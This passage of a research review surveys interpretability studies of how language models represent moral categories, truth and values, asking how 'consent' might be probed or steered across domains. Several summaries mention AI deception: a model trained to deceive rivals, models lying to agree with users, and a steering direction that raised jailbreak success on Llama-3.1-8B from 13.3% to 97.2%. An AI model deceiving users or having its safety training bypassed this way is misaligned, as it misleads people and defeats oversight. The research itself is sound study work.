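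For the main test, they therefore measured how each pair's effects were divided among the heads. If e(i, h) is the effect of head h on pair i, then

share of head h on pair i = |e(i, h)| / Σ |e(i, h′)|

where the sum runs over all heads in the model. With "morally" in the prompt, the ten heads' share on moral pairs divided by their share on normative pairs was 1.00 on average across the 14 models (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, it was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96). The heads therefore did about as much of the work for a rude guest as for someone mocking a child. They didn't depend on the word "morally" either, since without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

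Liga and colleagues tested whether the models depend on these heads by replacing the heads' outputs with an average over all prompts. With "morally" in the prompt, the replacement removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs and 28% on normative pairs. Without the word, the figures were 18% and 21%. Replacing random sets of ten heads removed about 1% on average. Two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2B, are poor evidence because replacing almost any ten heads could destroy their preferences.

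The heads also affect the model's verdicts on sentences outside these pairs. On 400 sentences from ETHICS, a public test of moral judgment, replacing the heads' outputs removed 37 to 39% of the difference between the model's verdicts on acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads.

The heads seem to contribute to evaluation in general, somewhat more when a person is involved, so even "normative" may be too narrow a description of them. They accounted for about a fifth more of the effect on normative pairs than on descriptive ones, but all the descriptive pairs were about things rather than people. A further test used 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody's conduct is at issue, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share of the effect was the same on these pairs as on normative ones. With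 the word, their share was about halfway between their shares on normative pairs and on pairs about things.

Liga and colleagues also chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half, which helps check whether the earlier search picked the wrong heads. On the test half, the ratio of moral to normative share was 1.04 with "morally" and 0.99 without. Heads chosen using normative pairs favoured their own category about as much or slightly more (1.01 and 1.12).

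A better objection is that the heads may partly help the models put a verdict into words. When the models chose between "Option A" and "Option B", with no evaluative words in the prompt or the answer, replacing the ten heads did more damage than replacing any of the random sets in only 6 of the 14 models for moral pairs and 7 for normative pairs. In the remaining models, the heads may matter mainly for producing words like "good" and "wrong".

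Other measurements also point to shared processing. Liga and colleagues copied the hidden state at the last token from one version to the other, layer by layer, to find where the difference between the versions reached that token. Half of the preference was present there about two thirds of the way through the layers when the prompt included "morally", and about halfway through when it didn't. These depths were nearly the same for moral and normative pairs. The direction from unacceptable to acceptable versions was also similar for the two kinds of pair, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94 three quarters of the way through the models. Adding a combined direction to the hidden state made the verdict more favourable for moral, normative and descriptive phrases in all 14 models.

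### Features that follow the word "morally"

The dictionary features gave a different result. Liga and colleagues searched 14 dictionaries, trained on seven of the models, for features whose activation changed more between the versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair. They found 37 to 222 such features in each dictionary.

Far fewer features distinguished moral from normative pairs, but the researchers showed that the features responded largely to the prompts' last words rather than to norms in general. In their first set of prompts, the moral and normative pairs ended in "is morally", and most neutral ones ended in "is typically". In a dictionary for Llama-3.2-1B, the features had an average activation of 0.150 on moral prompts and 0.001 on neutral ones. When the researchers swapped these endings, activation rose to 0.096 on the neutral prompts and fell to 0.007 on the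 moral ones.

The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 dictionaries. When the prompt ended in "is morally", the features were 70 to 99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. For example, "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them nearly as much as a sentence about mocking a child. Without "morally", their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33% of its previous level.

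Liga and colleagues also tried other words and positions. The middle column of the table shows the features' median activity on moral phrases across the ten dictionaries from layer 7 or deeper. The last column shows how many of the 14 dictionaries had more features that distinguished moral from normative pairs than features that distinguished some kinds of norm from others.

| Prompt | Activation compared with "is morally" | Dictionaries in which moral pairs stood apart |
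|---|---|---|
| "… is morally" | 1.00 | 12 |
| "… is ethically" | 0.79 | 7 |
| "Morally speaking, … is" | 0.18 | 9 |
| "… is socially" | 0.50 | 2 |
| "… is logically" | 0.31 | 0 |
| "… is" | 0.16 | 3 |

The features from the original search depend on the word at the end of the prompt, where the researchers measured them. "Morally speaking" at the start hardly activated them, although it requires the same judgment. Moral pairs, however, were distinct from the other pairs in most dictionaries whether the moral word came at the start or the end. This may be partly because "morally" suits moral phrases better than the other phrases. The etiquette pairs were distinct in five dictionaries with "socially", which suits etiquette, but in none with "morally".

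Some features do respond to content. Liga and colleagues had selected smaller sets of features by comparing moral with normative pairs. In 11 of the 14 dictionaries, these sets were much less active on descriptive phrases than on moral ones, even when "morally" was present. The team also used half of the new pairs to find such features, then tested the effect of removing them on the other half. Without "morally" in the prompt, removing them reduced the preference on moral pairs by 5 to 10% in four of the ten dictionaries tested and had little effect on the other pairs.

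The dictionaries missed most of what changed within each pair, which limits all these results. Let d be the difference between the hidden states for the two versions, and d̂ the difference between the dictionary's approximations of them. Liga and colleagues calculated

R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

The score is 1 if the dictionary captures the whole difference and 0 if it shows none. When the prompt included "morally", the average score was below zero for 13 of the 14 dictionaries, which is worse than showing no difference, and 0.38 for the other. Without "morally", the averages ranged from 0.10 to 0.49.

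A dictionary can approximate each hidden state fairly well and still fail this test. In the dictionaries that the researchers examined in detail on their first set of pairs, the difference between versions made up 4 to 11% of a hidden state's squared length, while the approximation error was 16 to 29%. The error could similarly hide a change such as whether a doctor mentioned the main risk of an operation. If no feature responded to that change, that would be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

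### The models can tell which standard is at stake

The models may still distinguish morality from manners despite the shared heads. Liga and colleagues gave the models five worked examples, followed by prompts like "Greeting the host when you arrive at a party is a matter of", and compared the probabilities of words for the five standards. The word for the raters' standard was the most probable for 81 to 92% of the prompts, compared with 20% by chance. Without the examples, the figure was 54 to 76%.

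The hidden states distinguish moral from normative pairs even when the prompt doesn't ask about the difference. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated next-word probabilities from earlier layers with a Jacobian lens, which approximates the remaining layers with a linear map. After prompts that ended in just "is", words like "morality" were more probable for a randomly chosen moral pair than for a randomly chosen normative one 95 to 99% of the time at the best layer.

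The models' verdicts seem to depend little on this information. Removing the direction for moral words, or replacing it with the direction for another standard, reduced the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models. In those seven, the preference on other pairs fell less or not at all. The eighth, Llama-3.2-1B, showed no reduction specific to moral pairs.

Information about the standard is also widespread among the heads. When "morally" was absent, a classifier could identify the standard from what the ten shared heads add to the hidden state, with a median accuracy of 83%. But it did just as well on the output of ten random heads, so the high accuracy doesn't show that the shared heads do anything special.

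The pairs about different standards also differ in topic, so the classifier might have learned the topic instead. To test this, Liga and colleagues wrote 35 sets of matched phrases, such as "Driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" and the same phrase with "your own seatbelt". The first is mainly a moral matter, while the second is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the main pairs gave the higher moral score to the correct phrase about 90% of the time. This is good evidence that the models distinguish the standards themselves.

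The evidence from neurons is less convincing. In four Llama models, disabling a few hundred neurons selected for distinguishing moral from normative pairs reduced the preference on moral pairs by 5 to 9% when the word "morally" was absent. But on the matched phrases, disabling the same neurons had almost the same effect on the moral and imprudent versions. In Llama-3.2-1B, the reductions were 5.9% and 5.4%. The neurons probably respond more to the kind of harm than to whether it is a moral matter.

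### What this means for "consent"

Liga and colleagues don't print any consent pairs or report a separate result for consent, in either the main text or the appendices. If the 80 moral pairs are spread evenly over the six standards, only about 13 concern consent, and the overall average could hide a different result for them. For example, if the ratio of moral to normative share were 1.3 for the consent pairs and 0.94 for the rest, the overall ratio would still be about 1.00. The researchers have released the pairs, so someone could check this, although 13 pairs would give only a rough answer.

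The study shows how one model can contain evidence that seems to support each view of "consent". Suppose a researcher finds ten heads that matter for consent in medicine, sex, contract and data protection. These heads might represent a single variable for consent, but if they matter just as much for judging a badly trimmed hedge, the shared variable would be something like "good or bad". To support the one-variable view, the researcher would need to find a component that the model uses in all the domains of consent but not in other judgments.

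The danger for the family view is that information can be readable from a model without having much effect on what the model does. Even if a classifier can tell medical from contractual consent, the model may use the same mechanism for both when deciding whether someone did wrong. A few features may also respond mainly to the word, as those for "morally" did. This could be true of the consent features in public dictionaries, whose labels don't distinguish the word from the situation.

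The shared heads fit one part of the function view, since a single mechanism produces verdicts by many standards and the context determines which standard applies. This resembles Kratzer's account of "must", in which the word keeps its meaning while the premises change. The comparison is tentative because Liga and colleagues can't tell exactly what the heads compute.

Their method would be easy to adapt to consent. A researcher could use pairs like these:

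| Pair | Contains "consent" | Changes whether someone consented |
|---|---|---|
| Filming a patient with / without her consent | Yes | Yes |
| Filming a patient after she said yes / no | No | Yes |
| Filing the consent forms in order / at random | Yes | No |
| Greeting / avoiding the host at a party | No | No |

A component that tracks consent should matter for both pairs about filming but not for the pairs about the forms or the party. A feature for the word should be active on every phrase that contains "consent", regardless of what the phrase describes. General evaluation heads should matter for all four pairs. The researcher would need many pairs of each kind in every domain and would have to ask people whether the intended contrast is clear, because the patient's "yes" isn't consent if she was unconscious a minute earlier and didn't understand the question.

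### Do moral categories have separate directions?

Two other studies start from Moral Foundations Theory, which divides morality into categories such as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These categories are broader than "consent", but they raise a similar question about whether related moral concepts share a direction or each have their own.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each of the five moral categories, and a similar number describing breaches of social convention. For each category and layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last token and subtracted the same average for the convention breaches. The resulting direction should leave out whatever moral and conventional wrongs have in common.

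In all seven base models, Reddit posts that people had labelled with a category projected further on average along the matching direction than the social-convention baseline did, at the best layer. The separation was 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the projections follow bell curves of equal width, a post from the category scores higher than a baseline text about 55 to 69% of the time. The directions therefore transfer to ordinary writing, but they separate the categories from the baseline only modestly, and choosing the best layer somewhat inflates the figures.

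Steering had clearer effects. Yu and colleagues added each direction to the hidden state and had the model answer a standard questionnaire about the five categories. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the score for that category rose roughly in proportion to steering strength. In most of the cases they tested, steering with ten dictionary features close to the direction worked at least as well. The directions can therefore influence answers, but a rise in the care score doesn't by itself show that a direction is specific to care, because the scores for other categories could rise too.

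*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compares the directions with one another. The researcher trained linear probes on three OLMo base models, using 32 pairs of sentences for each of six categories (the sixth is liberty). Each pair contained a moral sentence and a neutral one matched in topic, length and grammar. Each category's direction was its probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1.

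At layer 7 of the 1-billion-parameter model, the six directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26. If each direction is the sum of a part shared by all six and a unique part at right angles to all the other parts, the shared part makes up 26% of its squared length. The researcher calls this "integration", as opposed to one moral direction or six unrelated ones.

The similarity between concept directions depends heavily on the neutral sentences used to compute them. Six non-moral concepts, including verb tense, formality and sentiment, had an average similarity of only 0.013 when each had its own matched neutral sentences. When all six shared one set, the average was 0.53, because every direction then pointed away from the same texts. A study that compared medical, sexual and contractual consent with one set of neutral texts could likewise find a "shared consent direction" that was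 mostly a direction away from those texts.

The researcher concludes that the common part is moral relative to the non-moral concepts, but acknowledges that it could reflect emotional charge instead. Liga and colleagues' results suggest another possibility, that it reflects evaluation in general. The comparison with non-moral concepts can't rule this out, because care and fairness are both kinds of value, while verb tense and formality are so loosely related that we wouldn't expect their directions to have a common part. Etiquette, prudence and taste would be a better comparison.

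The directions also depend on the texts used to find them. As a check, the researcher computed new directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 published moral scenarios. The similarity between the old and new directions for the same category was only 0.07 to 0.21. Directions for different categories in the original set were more similar, averaging 0.41 by the same method, though at a different layer. The new directions were bound to be noisy with five scenarios per category, but a direction labelled "care" clearly contains a lot besides care.

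### How the three studies fit together

All three studies found that models contain information about moral categories, and none found a separate mechanism for moral verdicts. Yu and colleagues describe the categories as distinct dimensions, while *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* emphasises what they share. These descriptions are largely compatible, because with an average similarity of 0.26, most of each direction is specific to its category. Yu and colleagues also subtracted social conventions, which would remove an evaluative component shared by the categories, whereas subtracting a neutral sentence would leave it in.

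The larger disagreement is over how much the categories matter. Yu and colleagues reliably moved questionnaire scores by adding a category direction, but Liga and colleagues changed verdicts by only a few per cent when they removed one. Adding a direction shows that it can change an answer, while removing it shows how much the model normally depends on it. The answers also differ, because the questionnaire covers categories such as care and loyalty directly, while completing "is morally" requires a judgment of right or wrong.

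Another of Liga and colleagues' experiments supports this explanation. Adding the direction from normative to moral phrases made words for morality more likely after "is a matter of" in all 14 models. When the prompt asked for a verdict without the word "morally", the same direction made the models more negative about moral, normative and descriptive phrases alike. So a direction can strongly affect how a model labels a case without selectively changing its judgment of moral cases. Steering along a "consent" direction might likewise make a model mention consent more often without improving its judgments of whether a patient's agreement was valid.

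The studies also differ on how closely the categories follow Moral Foundations Theory, which groups care with fairness, and loyalty with authority and sanctity. Yu and colleagues report that steering reproduced the known link between the second group and conservative political views. In the OLMo models, the directions didn't form the predicted groups, and clusters of hidden states made without using the labels barely matched the six categories (a score of 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match). The test of the predicted groups was too weak to rule them out, because there are only ten ways to split six categories into two groups of three.

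The mismatch between the clusters and the moral categories matters for "consent" because the family view predicts groups with gaps between them. In the same models, probes distinguished each moral category from neutral text almost perfectly, so a category can be easy to detect without forming a cluster. If the hidden states at "consent" don't cluster by domain, the model may still distinguish the domains, but a researcher would need labelled examples to find the difference.

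The OLMo study also tested 300 dilemmas in which two categories conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain, but the results were more tentative. If a model represented the nurse's dilemma as a blend of care and authority, the dilemma's direction should lie in the plane spanned by the care and authority directions. On average, only about 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the matching plane, compared with 4% for planes from unrelated categories. The part outside the plane may partly reflect style, because the dilemmas were short narratives and the original sentences were plain statements. Consent to share medical records similarly mixes the medical and data-protection senses of "consent". Before concluding that a model doesn't represent such mixed cases as a blend of the two senses, a researcher would need to write the medical, data-protection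 and mixed cases in the same style.

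## Whether a direction found in one context works in another

A developer who wanted to monitor whether a model respects consent would probably start with a single domain, because labelled examples take a lot of work to write. They might collect a few hundred stories about operations and train a probe to detect whether the patient consented. The direction this probe finds is useful for the general rule "respect consent" only if it also works in other domains, such as when a user wants to pressure a partner into sex or hide a data-sharing clause in a contract. Transfer is therefore the most practical of the tests, since it measures whether one direction can detect consent across domains, however many features or clusters the model has.

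A direction can transfer to a new context for detecting consent but not for steering the model, or the reverse. For example, a probe trained on medical stories might still distinguish consent from its absence in stories about website cookies, even if steering with the medical direction doesn't have the same effect there as in stories about operations. Detection is enough for monitoring, but a developer who wants to make the model more careful about consent needs steering to transfer.

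No one seems to have published a test of either kind for consent across domains. The closest experiments concern truth, ordinary concepts and the values that models express in their answers.

### Truth in several domains

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, ran much the same test for truth. They used five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical statements such as "I told the jury the correct information". An ethical statement counted as true if people generally consider the behaviour it describes ethical. They trained a probe on each kind in Llama-3.3-70B and tested it on the others. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

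Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and the probes transferred well among all five kinds. They failed when the model lied to agree with a user's stated opinion, and when the prompt told it to pretend to be a dishonest person (AUROC around 0.55). But a probe trained on all the data did well in every case.

The transfer between facts and ethics is encouraging for a general consent probe. But if a probe trained on factual statements can also identify good conduct, it may track something broader than truth, such as approval. A probe trained on medical consent could likewise work on cookie consent by detecting that something is wrong, rather than that consent is missing. This would fit the general evaluation heads that Liga and colleagues found.

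Ying and colleagues conclude from the joint probe that a general truth direction exists. This is weaker than it sounds, because a joint probe can succeed even if the domains share nothing. Suppose the four domains of consent have directions d₁ to d₄, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The hidden state in domain i is dᵢ if the person consented and −dᵢ if not. The probe

w = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄

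gives w · dᵢ = 1 and w · (−dᵢ) = −1, so it classifies every case correctly. A probe trained on only the first three domains would score every case in the fourth as 0, which is no better than guessing. A study of consent should therefore leave out a whole domain during training and test on it afterwards.

Steering gave a different result from reading when Ying and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Directions from single domains multiplied the odds of a correct answer over an incorrect one by about 1.05 on average, while a general direction multiplied them by about 0.93. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of narrower ones that actually affect the answers, as in the example with d₁ to d₄. However, these effects are small, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that a test of factual questions favours directions from factual domains.

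They also found that a version of cosine similarity, weighted by how hidden states vary in the new domain, predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity). This is partly to be expected, because the weighted measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores in the new domain, where the second probe was already nearly always right. But the low figure for ordinary cosine similarity suggests that using it to compare consent directions could be misleading.

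Perfect transfer can be misleading too. *Rift* (2026) describes probes trained to detect a small Qwen model's lies about 12 facts in each of geography, science and history. When probes trained on one subject were tested on another, all six pairings had an AUROC of 1.000, but *Rift* warns that the probes may have detected a template that the lies shared. The same problem would arise with four sets of consent stories if every story ended in "she said yes" or "she said no".

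### When two labels agree in training

A probe can also fail in a new domain because its training examples fit more than one property it could be measuring. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows this with a game where the prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one. In conversations with allies, the true number always matches the answer the model should give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. The two always differ in conversations with rivals.

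Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it deceived rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number in conversations with rivals, so it ranked nearly everything backwards. The true number was clearly still readable from the same hidden states, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on them. The first probe's failure therefore doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so better labels may not explain all of the improvement.

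Consent has the same ambiguity, because willingness and permission usually go together in medical stories. A probe trained on these stories to detect willingness might track permission instead, and would then be wrong when Maya changes her mind about the car. A researcher might take this error as evidence that the model has separate medical and contractual senses of "consent". The remedy is to include medical stories in which willingness and permission differ. For example, Carol was willing to give her sister a kidney but was legally too young, and a surgeon is allowed to treat an unconscious patient in an emergency even if the patient hasn't agreed.

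Training a new probe for every context can also make comparisons between contexts misleading. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of the instructions for the game. Probes trained separately on each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 in conversations with rivals, while a single probe trained on a reference version had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000 on the same 14 versions. For one version, the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986, although both classified conversations with allies perfectly. If a researcher trains one probe on medical consent and another on contractual consent, a difference between their directions may therefore reflect the training more than the model.

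### Directions that reverse during a conversation

The context can change even when the question stays the same. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question with both possible answers. They took the hidden state at "Yes" or "No" and trained a probe to tell whether that answer was factually correct. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

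margin = Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, wrong answer)]

where the sum runs over the questions. The margin is positive if the probe ranks the answers correctly overall and negative if it ranks them the wrong way round.

In a first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and the conversation included two examples of reversed answers. The margins became negative for both factual questions and a separate ethics probe. The ethics result is the most relevant to value words, but it is ambiguous in the way Jayabahu describes. In an ordinary conversation, the ethical answer is also the one the model should give, and the ethics probe's training examples didn't include cases where the two differ. Lampinen and colleagues recognised this problem and trained a new factuality probe on data that included opposite-day examples.

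They then replayed two longer conversations to the model. In one, a chatbot discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe still ranked the answers to general science questions correctly after both conversations. But its margin became negative for questions about each conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). The model's answers changed in the same way.

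| Questions | Correct answers with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Further tests suggest the role the model plays matters more than the topic. In a conversation where two chatbots argued about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. It changed much less after the model told a science fiction story about a conscious language model. After an extra exchange in which the model criticised its own claims about chakras, the margin moved part of the way back. The reversal also appeared in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, but hardly in the 4-billion-parameter version. The reversal was fairly consistent across the layers where the probe worked,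 so it isn't the rotation between layers that Yang and colleagues describe.

To steer the model, Lampinen and colleagues needed a direction that was present before it answered, so they trained another probe to predict from the preceding token whether the answer would be "Yes". With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model say "Yes" more often. It still did so after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made the model say "Yes" less often to questions about chakras. The effect of adding a direction can therefore reverse between contexts, but two conversations are too few to tell how often this happens.

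Other probes work better in new contexts. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models by instructing each model to be at one extreme or the other of each concept. The probes still separated the extremes in turns 2 to 10 of a conversation for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and the difference was statistically significant in 31. But the average scores drifted, with wellbeing falling by 0.63 standard deviations between turns 1 and 10. A consent probe with a fixed threshold could therefore start giving false alarms late in a conversation even if it still ranked cases correctly.

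### Borrowing a steering direction

Steering can fail to transfer even when nobody is playing a role. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* examines this for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It measures how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability of next tokens that occur in texts about the concept but not in neutral texts. For a small push along some direction,

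change in expression ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

Capacity is how much the push changes the model's predictions overall. Responsiveness is how much more likely the concept's words can still become in that context. Alignment is how much the push favours those words over others, and it can be negative.

The researchers used this to compute the most effective direction for a concept at each hidden state h:

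v*(h) ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹g

Here g is the direction along which the concept's probability rises fastest, G measures how much a push in each direction changes the model's predictions, and λ is a small number that keeps the calculation stable. The formula favours directions that promote the concept without disturbing other predictions. For each concept, the researchers calculated v* at several positions in eight neutral texts. They compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity, then tested how well a direction from one context worked in another.

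| Measure | Early layers | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity between the best directions for one concept in two contexts | Close to 0 | Below 0.2 in most models |
| Alignment of a borrowed direction, where the context's own direction scores 1 | Below 0.1 | At most 0.4 |

In later layers, directions for the same concept were more alike than directions for different concepts, so the contexts had something in common. They can share more than the similarities suggest. If many directions of length 1 have an average cosine similarity of 0.2 with one another, their average has a cosine similarity of about √0.2, or 0.45, with each of them. A single consent direction could therefore have some effect in every context, even if it were far from the best choice in all of them.

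These results fit the function view better than the other two, but they don't show that the concept has a different representation in each context. The best direction depends on which words can come next. "Consent" would be a noun after "The patient gave her" and a verb after "The patient didn't", so the directions that make it more likely might differ even if the model represented consent identically in both sentences.

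The effect of steering can also depend on which token in a text is steered. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the researchers added a direction for green to change the final prediction. Adding it at the word "green" had 3.2 times as much effect as adding it at the last word, mainly because alignment was 0.88 at "green" and only 0.14 at the last word. Someone who steered a cookie notice at the wrong token might wrongly conclude that a medical consent direction doesn't work in that notice.

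Across 16,000 ordinary texts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make a direction suppress its own concept. So a consent direction found in medical texts could fail on a cookie notice simply because no word about consent fits in the next position.

Some directions detect a concept well but steer the model poorly, partly because of how researchers find them. Restricting probes to directions with high capacity improved median steering performance by 17 to 118%, depending on the model, while median accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. A consent direction that detects the concept well but steers poorly might therefore be easy to improve.

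Other studies found that a direction that detects a concept well may not steer the model well. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports this for deception. Sadeghi and Becker moved directions for truthfulness and sentiment from one model to another. Probes kept 81 to 91% of their above-chance performance, while steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons. But nine of the comparisons were inconclusive by the criteria they had set in advance. They also steered models towards saying "I don't know". This raised the rate of such answers by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions where the model had been wrong and unsure, but only by 2 to 5 points where it had been wrong and confident.

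### Values that a model expresses

Most research on values in language models studies the values that models express, not how they represent value words. A direction that makes a model kinder may not respond to the word "kindness" or to a story in which someone is kind. Similarly, a direction that makes a model reluctant to override people's wishes might not indicate whether a patient in a story consented to an operation.

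Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared two ways of finding such a direction for ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, benevolence and tradition. For the intrinsic direction, they collected a model's answers to real users' questions without telling it to favour any value. They averaged the hidden states over answers that expressed a value and subtracted the average over answers that didn't. For the prompted direction, they did the same with answers the model gave when told to prioritise the value.

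They steered Qwen2.5-7B with each direction, both before and after removing its overlap with the other. The table shows the average increase in how strongly the model expressed a value.

| Direction | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic without the overlap | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted without the overlap | 1.62 | 0.52 |

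The figures are averages over the ten values and five languages, although all the directions came from English text. The effects were generally smaller in Chinese and Korean than in English but were still substantial, so control transferred well between languages.

Han and colleagues conclude that the prompted and intrinsic directions share a component, but that the prompted direction contains more than that component. The questionnaire results support this, since the prompted direction kept most of its effect after the shared component was removed and the intrinsic direction did not. In free answers, however, each direction kept about half of its effect.

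Subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value gave better evidence. The ten differences were fairly similar to one another (average cosine similarity 0.476), which suggests that they had little to do with any particular value. Adding their average made models follow instructions more readily, including harmful ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safety training from 13.3% to 97.2% on one test set. A developer who found a "consent direction" by telling a model to respect consent could therefore end up with a direction that partly represents obedience, and it would transfer to every domain for that reason rather than because it represents consent.

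Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, tested whether steering a model towards one value also affects how it expresses others. They used a 20-value version of Schwartz's theory, which places values on a circle, with compatible ones such as benevolence and universalism close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. They used several methods to find a steering direction for each value, then steered towards one value at a time and measured how often the model chose answers that expressed each of the others.

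Some values are easier to steer towards than others, and some directions affect everything. To remove these general effects, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average for each steering direction and each target value. If T(A, B) is what remains when steering towards A and testing B, and k is the number of steps between them on the circle, their score is

(1/380) Σ T(A, B) · cos(k × 18°)

summed over all 380 ordered pairs. A high score means that steering helps nearby values more than opposite ones.

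Methods that compare the hidden states of contrasting answers had high scores. Methods that adjust a direction until the model gives the desired answer scored close to zero, although they steered the model towards the target value about as well. The first group's directions also resembled Schwartz's circle more closely. The best method's rank correlation between the similarity of two directions and the closeness of their values on the circle was 0.51 in Qwen3.5-9B's base model and 0.33 in the version trained to follow instructions. Two directions for consent that work equally well in medicine could therefore behave very differently elsewhere, which is a reason to test directions found by more than one method.

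The evidence for a match with human values is weaker than the paper suggests. Its very small p-values, such as 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, were calculated as if all 190 pairs of values were independent, although the pairs come from only 20 directions. The transfer score measures relative effects, so it could be high even if steering towards benevolence reduced universalism, as long as it reduced power more. Many of the source texts express several values at once, which could make the directions for neighbouring values similar. The difference between methods remained when the researchers favoured texts with a single label, but the correlations fell.

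Neither study tests whether one value's direction works across domains. To test this for consent, researchers could find a direction that makes a model more respectful of patients' refusals and check whether it also makes the model more respectful of website visitors' refusals of cookies. The result would be useful, but it wouldn't show how the model represents the word "consent" or whether the model can tell when someone has consented.

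### Why transfer fails

A direction can fail to transfer between contexts even when the word's sense stays the same. Lampinen and colleagues asked the same questions in the same words before and after each conversation, and the probe's ranking still reversed. So if a medical consent direction failed on cookie notices, the failure alone would not show that "consent" has different senses in the two domains. None of the studies rules out different senses, however, because none compares two senses of a value word.

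Another explanation is that the researcher estimated the direction badly. Random error can't easily explain the reversals in conversations, because the same probe ranked answers about chakras correctly beforehand and still ranked general facts correctly afterwards. Ambiguous training labels are harder to rule out, because the opposite-day examples trained the factuality probe to separate correct answers from reversed ones, but not from what a character who believes in chakras would say.

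A change of role explains the reversals better than a change of topic alone, since the story about a conscious language model had much less effect than the conversation. A researcher who takes medical examples of "consent" from textbooks and sexual ones from role-play could therefore mistake a difference in role for a difference in sense.

The representation may also have moved, with the model still distinguishing correct answers about chakras but along a different direction. Lampinen and colleagues don't establish whether this happened. Or the direction may always have tracked what the current speaker would say, and the speaker changed. A researcher could train a new probe on answers given late in many such conversations and test it on conversations it hadn't seen. If the new probe ranked the correct answers higher, the model would still contain the information, as it did in Jayabahu's game.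 To learn whether the information had moved or the first probe had measured something else from the start, the researcher would also need to test the new probe on the early part of the conversation.
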